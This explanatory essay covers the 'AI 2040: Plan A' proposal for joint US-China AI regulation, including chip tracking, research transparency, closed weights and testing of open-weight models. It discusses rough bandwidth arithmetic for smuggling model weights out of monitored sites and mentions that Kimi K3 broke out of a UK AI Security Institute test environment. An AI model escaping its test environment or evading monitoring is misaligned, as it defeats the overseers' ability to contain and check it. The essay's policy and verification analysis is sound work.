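In the scenario, the American government decides in the late 2020s that AI development is getting out of control, but fears that slowing down alone would hand China the advantage. It proposes joint regulation. China accepts because it has similar worries and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose writer contributed to the scenario, explains that the deal has to work even if each side expects the other to cheat. It has five main parts:

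1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips. Chipmakers may sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries check them.
2. Both countries declare their existing chips, and investigators trace the rest through sales records. The group expects to find 98.5%.
3. Owners move the chips to licensed data centres, where the other country's auditors and monitoring equipment can check what they are doing. The equipment would take one or two years to develop.
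4. All new training stops for about six months in 2029.
5. Training resumes under a limit on capability, which both countries raise at the same speed. In the mid-2030s they stop again, at about the level of the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment until about 2040.

"AI 2040: Plan A" opposes a permanent halt, partly because treaties collapse. The agreements that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted about thirty years, but the 2015 deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The other reason is that a secret project using the 1.5% of chips that go undetected could eventually set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. Plan A estimates that this would take more than a decade.

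That calculation is only as reliable as its inputs, and AI Futures Project says it is very uncertain about the future of AI. Koopmanschap and Barten thought investigators might fail to account for about 5% of the world's chips, which would allow a secret project more than three times as many chips as in that calculation.

### Open research and closed weights

The group calls its central rule Total Research Transparency. Companies would do all their training and experiments in special research data centres and keep complete logs. Anyone could ask to see the code, the results of experiments or the reasoning that models write out, and whatever left the site would go into a public database. The public could also buy computing time there and run experiments, including fine-tuning, on the newest models, with the same access as the companies' staff.

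Plan A would put weights, some training data and a few other sensitive items in a store that no person can open. It would neither publish the weights nor share them between the two governments. Copies of finished models would go to separate data centres that run only approved models and send out only their answers, so customers worldwide could still use the models.

To stop anyone from smuggling weights out, the research sites could send out only about one megabyte per second in total. At that rate, a thief could send out Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of files in 18 days. Astral Codex Ten says that stealing a model over the network would take decades, but a model would have to be about 400 times larger than K3 for the theft to take 20 years. For a model of K3's size, the better protection is that companies and the public would bid for the outgoing capacity and the public database would keep a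 copy of everything sent. A thief would have to buy most of the capacity and disguise the weights as something harmless.

The group gives two reasons for not publishing frontier weights. Secret projects could use them to start an intelligence explosion, and anyone could remove the safeguards, which would help terrorists design biological weapons. In the scenario's default course, AI goes from outperforming top human experts to superintelligence in only two months.

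Critics objected that a ban on open weights would end the privacy of running a model on one's own servers. They compared this privacy to strong encryption, which protects everyone even though few people choose it deliberately. A co-author replied that Plan A would still work tolerably without the ban. He accepted that terrorists would then probably engineer pandemics eventually, but hoped that better defences could prevent the worst. The ban therefore seems less essential to verification than to protection against biological attacks.

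### What a violator gains from methods and from weights

Plan A treats published training methods and open weights very differently, mainly because someone who downloads the weights can go straight to post-training. Someone who reads about a better training method still has to train a model with it, which takes chips that inspectors can look for.

A limited supply of chips would severely but not completely constrain a secret project. In the scenario, such a project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research, so the declared laboratories have about 200 times as much computing power as the secret project. But 500,000 H100s running at half speed could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP, the level that *A Narrow Path* would ban, in about six and a half weeks with 16-bit numbers, or half that with 8-bit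 numbers. The project would be far behind only because the declared laboratories would have moved on to much larger runs.

Published methods would make each hidden chip more productive. The group compared Total Research Transparency with two more secretive arrangements and made a very rough guess at how much algorithmic progress would leak from each. In "filtered transparency", American and Chinese auditors see everything, but the public gets edited reports. In "algorithmic security", researchers live on a sealed site and cannot communicate with anyone outside.

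Suppose better methods multiply the productivity of chips by g each year, and a share f of that progress leaks. After t years, a violator's chips are g^(f × t) times as productive as at the start. The table shows the results after five years for two rates of progress. The faster rate is the threefold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, and the slower one illustrates what an agreement might achieve by restricting research.

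| Arrangement | Share that leaks (the group's guess) | Gain if methods improve threefold a year | Gain if they improve 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total Research Transparency | 67% | 40-fold | 3.9-fold |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 13-fold | 2.6-fold |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 2.2-fold | 1.3-fold |

At the faster rate, publishing everything gives a violator 18 times as much as a sealed site would, and at the slower rate, three times as much. Slowing research therefore does more to limit what a violator gains than hiding it does, and the group gives the same answer to the objection that publication helps cheats. Plan A would restrict the discovery of new methods and let companies improve their models mostly by using more chips. Regulators would also steer companies towards advances that outsiders can't easily copy, such as large collections of training tasks or methods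 that help only at great scale.

Relying on more chips creates a different problem, because the time available to respond shrinks as compute grows. *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes putting China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where the other country could seize them. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own chips there before the other could take them.

In the comments on AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that open research would probably lead to a training method so efficient that a modest computer could become superhuman. He wanted governments to restrict what AI researchers may publish, as the United States does for nuclear weapons and military radar. One author replied that this would leave the public less able to judge the risks, but said he was open to stricter rules if the political will appeared. Another participant pointed out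 that secrecy would not keep the method from the two governments, because their inspectors would be in each other's laboratories, and that either government could then run it in secret.

That is a good reply for the United States and China, since they are also the most likely to have large numbers of hidden chips, but it doesn't help with everyone else. If a method ever let someone train a dangerous model on a few hundred chips, publishing the method would be nearly as bad as publishing the weights.

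### How open research helps inspectors

A supporter who works at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives the clearest account of the benefits in Planned Obsolescence. She describes how METR prepared a report on the risk of companies losing control of their own systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part, but METR had to justify each question in advance. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and the companies could black out whatever they liked. For months, only a small group inside METR could discuss everything the companies had shared.

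METR could ask about dangers it already knew of, such as models that reason in a form people cannot read, and all four companies said they didn't use such designs. It couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training in detail. Inspectors who can ask only prepared questions will probably miss a danger nobody has thought of. With open research, outsiders could examine the work before deciding what matters.

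Openness would also make the rules easier to write. Normally a rule has to cover every borderline case, because companies will exploit the gaps. If everyone can see what a company does, its competitors' researchers, who have the knowledge and the motive, can object when it violates the spirit of a vague rule. Plan A adds that someone cheating might outwit a few overworked government auditors but could not predict what thousands of strangers would look for in the logs.

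Publication would also remove some of the reason to cheat. For example, many researchers think unreadable reasoning would be dangerous, but each company has an incentive to explore it in case a rival does so first. If companies had to publish such work, they would see a rival's attempt immediately, and any advantage would go to everyone.

AI 2040: Plan A admits that publication could also discourage safety research. A company that cannot hide embarrassing results may avoid the experiments that would produce them, such as tests of whether its model misbehaves. Openness helps with verification only at declared sites. A secret project would publish nothing, so the two governments would still depend on tracing chips to find it.

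### Who decides, and who pays

Governments could observe a training practice and still disagree about whether it breaks the agreement. In the scenario, they stop a practice when most countries, weighted by their bargaining power, consider it unsafe. A critic of the plan objected that this is not a procedure at all. Radar can show that a country has launched nuclear missiles, but the warning that AI development has become dangerous would come from experts who often disagree. Governments would be making their economies vulnerable to each other without knowing how they would settle disputes.

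One author replied that even a loose arrangement would be better than the present situation, and invited critics to propose a better one. The critic has the stronger point, because although MIRI's fixed FLOP limits are crude, two hostile governments could at least agree on whether a run had exceeded them.

The METR employee accepts in Planned Obsolescence that Total Research Transparency would force the world's most powerful companies to give up immensely valuable secrets, and the United States to give up much of its lead over China. She expects governments to settle for outside auditors with less access, which is close to the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September 2026. Kokotajlo's group says that Plan A could also work with filtered transparency.

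Other countries would receive access to the models, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth from AI, according to Astral Codex Ten. This is more than most plans offer countries that would lose open models, though those countries would have little say in the rules.

Semafor compared the plan to a fairy tale in which the world's leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo told Semafor that he was aiming for careful analysis, not persuasion. The group puts the probability of Plan A at 3% to 15%, according to Timewell (2026), a company's guide to the scenario. The guide also reports that the group published tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August and that Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September.

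### Testing a rival's published models

Countries can already check one another's open-weight models without any deal, because anyone can download a model and test whether it meets a standard. No government has to take another's word or let in its inspectors. In June 2026 the researchers Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argued in The Wire China that this ability is rare and valuable between governments with so little trust in each other.

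Published weights also allow more thorough tests than a hosted service does. An evaluator can run the model privately, so the developer cannot see the questions or change the model during the test. The evaluator can also remove the safeguards and retrain the model for harmful tasks, to learn what a determined criminal could do with it. If American and Chinese researchers disagree about a result, both can repeat the test on identical files.

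The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested open models from DeepSeek and others for unsafe behaviour, using American models for comparison. The UK AI Security Institute saw Kimi K3 break out of a test environment. In a July 2026 study, it tested two open-weight models, on cyber tasks only, and found them 4 to 7 months behind closed models.

A government that sees a new hacking skill in a closed model could use the lag between closed and open models as a rough estimate of how long it has to repair vulnerable software before anyone can download a model with the same skill. The lower end of that estimate matches Epoch AI's figure of about four months for open models generally in 2026. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and the result is weak evidence about other dangers. Chinese open models come closest to American closed ones in programming. If the same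 is true of hacking, the lag may well be longer in biology.

Published weights could also help inspectors confirm which model a data centre is running. They could reproduce the model's outputs using their own copy, whereas checking a closed model this way would require access to secret weights.

Researchers disagree about whether weights reveal more than the training process does. Kokotajlo's group argued that training code and data are easier to audit, because weights are numbers that nobody can yet read. One commenter replied that researchers have more techniques for studying weights alone than for studying code and data alone. Another added that weights matter more as reinforcement learning makes up more of training, because the code doesn't show what a model learned from its own attempts. A member of the group conceded that it had overstated its case, since under Plan A most training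 data would stay in the closed store. Inspectors would learn most from both, which Plan A would partly allow by letting outsiders run experiments on models they can't copy.

### What published models leave out

A published model shows only the minimum its developer is capable of. A government that wanted to cheat could keep releasing good open models while training a better one in secret, and foreign testers who examined the open models would find nothing wrong.

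This evidence can get worse quickly, as Chinese companies' growing caution in late 2026 shows. Foreign researchers can test Alibaba's latest flagship model only as customers, and anyone who tests the weakened Hy4 will underestimate what Tencent can build. Open models reveal less about the companies that make them as those companies publish more responsibly.

Weights are also a poor guide to whether a developer obeyed a limit on training. The number of weights does not firmly limit the FLOP used to train them. DeepSeek-V3 and R1, for example, have the same number of weights, although R1 had much more reinforcement learning. Inspectors need data-centre records to check a compute threshold. Plan A would give them these records and access to unfinished models, neither of which they could get by testing published models.

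### A first subject for Washington and Beijing

Loke and Casper propose starting with something much smaller than Plan A, a working group of American and Chinese technical and policy experts that would meet regularly and take advice from the leading developers. If it went well, the group could write shared standards for high-risk open-weight models and later help to agree limits on dangerous capabilities in closed models too. Their article followed a summit between Trump and Xi in Beijing. According to American press reports, which neither government had confirmed, the subjects for discussion there included the misuse of open-source tools by terrorists and other non-state groups.

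They think both governments have reasons to agree. Washington's AI Action Plan supports open models and Beijing has made them central to its industrial policy, but a disaster involving an open model would probably turn the public against them in both countries. Neither country can deal with the danger alone, because models cross borders easily. Hugging Face is banned in China, yet The Wire China reports that 41% of the models people download from it come from Chinese companies.

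China has taken some steps that would fit such a plan. In 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, urged developers of open models to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and a government-affiliated think tank tested 15 leading Chinese open programming models for misuse and other risks. These tests resemble the American tests of DeepSeek closely enough for the two sides to compare methods. China's top diplomat also said in June that Beijing was speeding up its plans for a global AI cooperation organisation, though his remark did not concern open weights specifically.

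Loke and Casper acknowledge that either government could use safety standards as a weapon. American officials worry that China's lead in open models undermines their export controls, while Chinese officials value open models partly because these models weaken the controls. An American standard that failed mostly Chinese models would look like protectionism to Beijing, even if the test results were accurate.

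The bigger weakness is that foreign researchers can examine weights without permission only after the developer has published them, when nobody can recall them. A standard that aims to prevent harm has to apply before release, when a model intended for open release is as private as any other. Both governments have the beginnings of an earlier check. An American executive order of 2 June set up voluntary testing of high-risk frontier models before deployment, and China's draft export controls would give officials notice of some open releases.

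Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 suggests a practical way to test a model before its weights are published. The company sold access for ten days before it published the weights, so foreign evaluators could have tested the model as customers while Moonshot could still decide to withhold them. A shared rule might require a longer interval, with tests by both countries' institutes and a way to raise objections. The evaluators would need Moonshot's permission to fine-tune the model, and the Chinese government could still ignore their findings.
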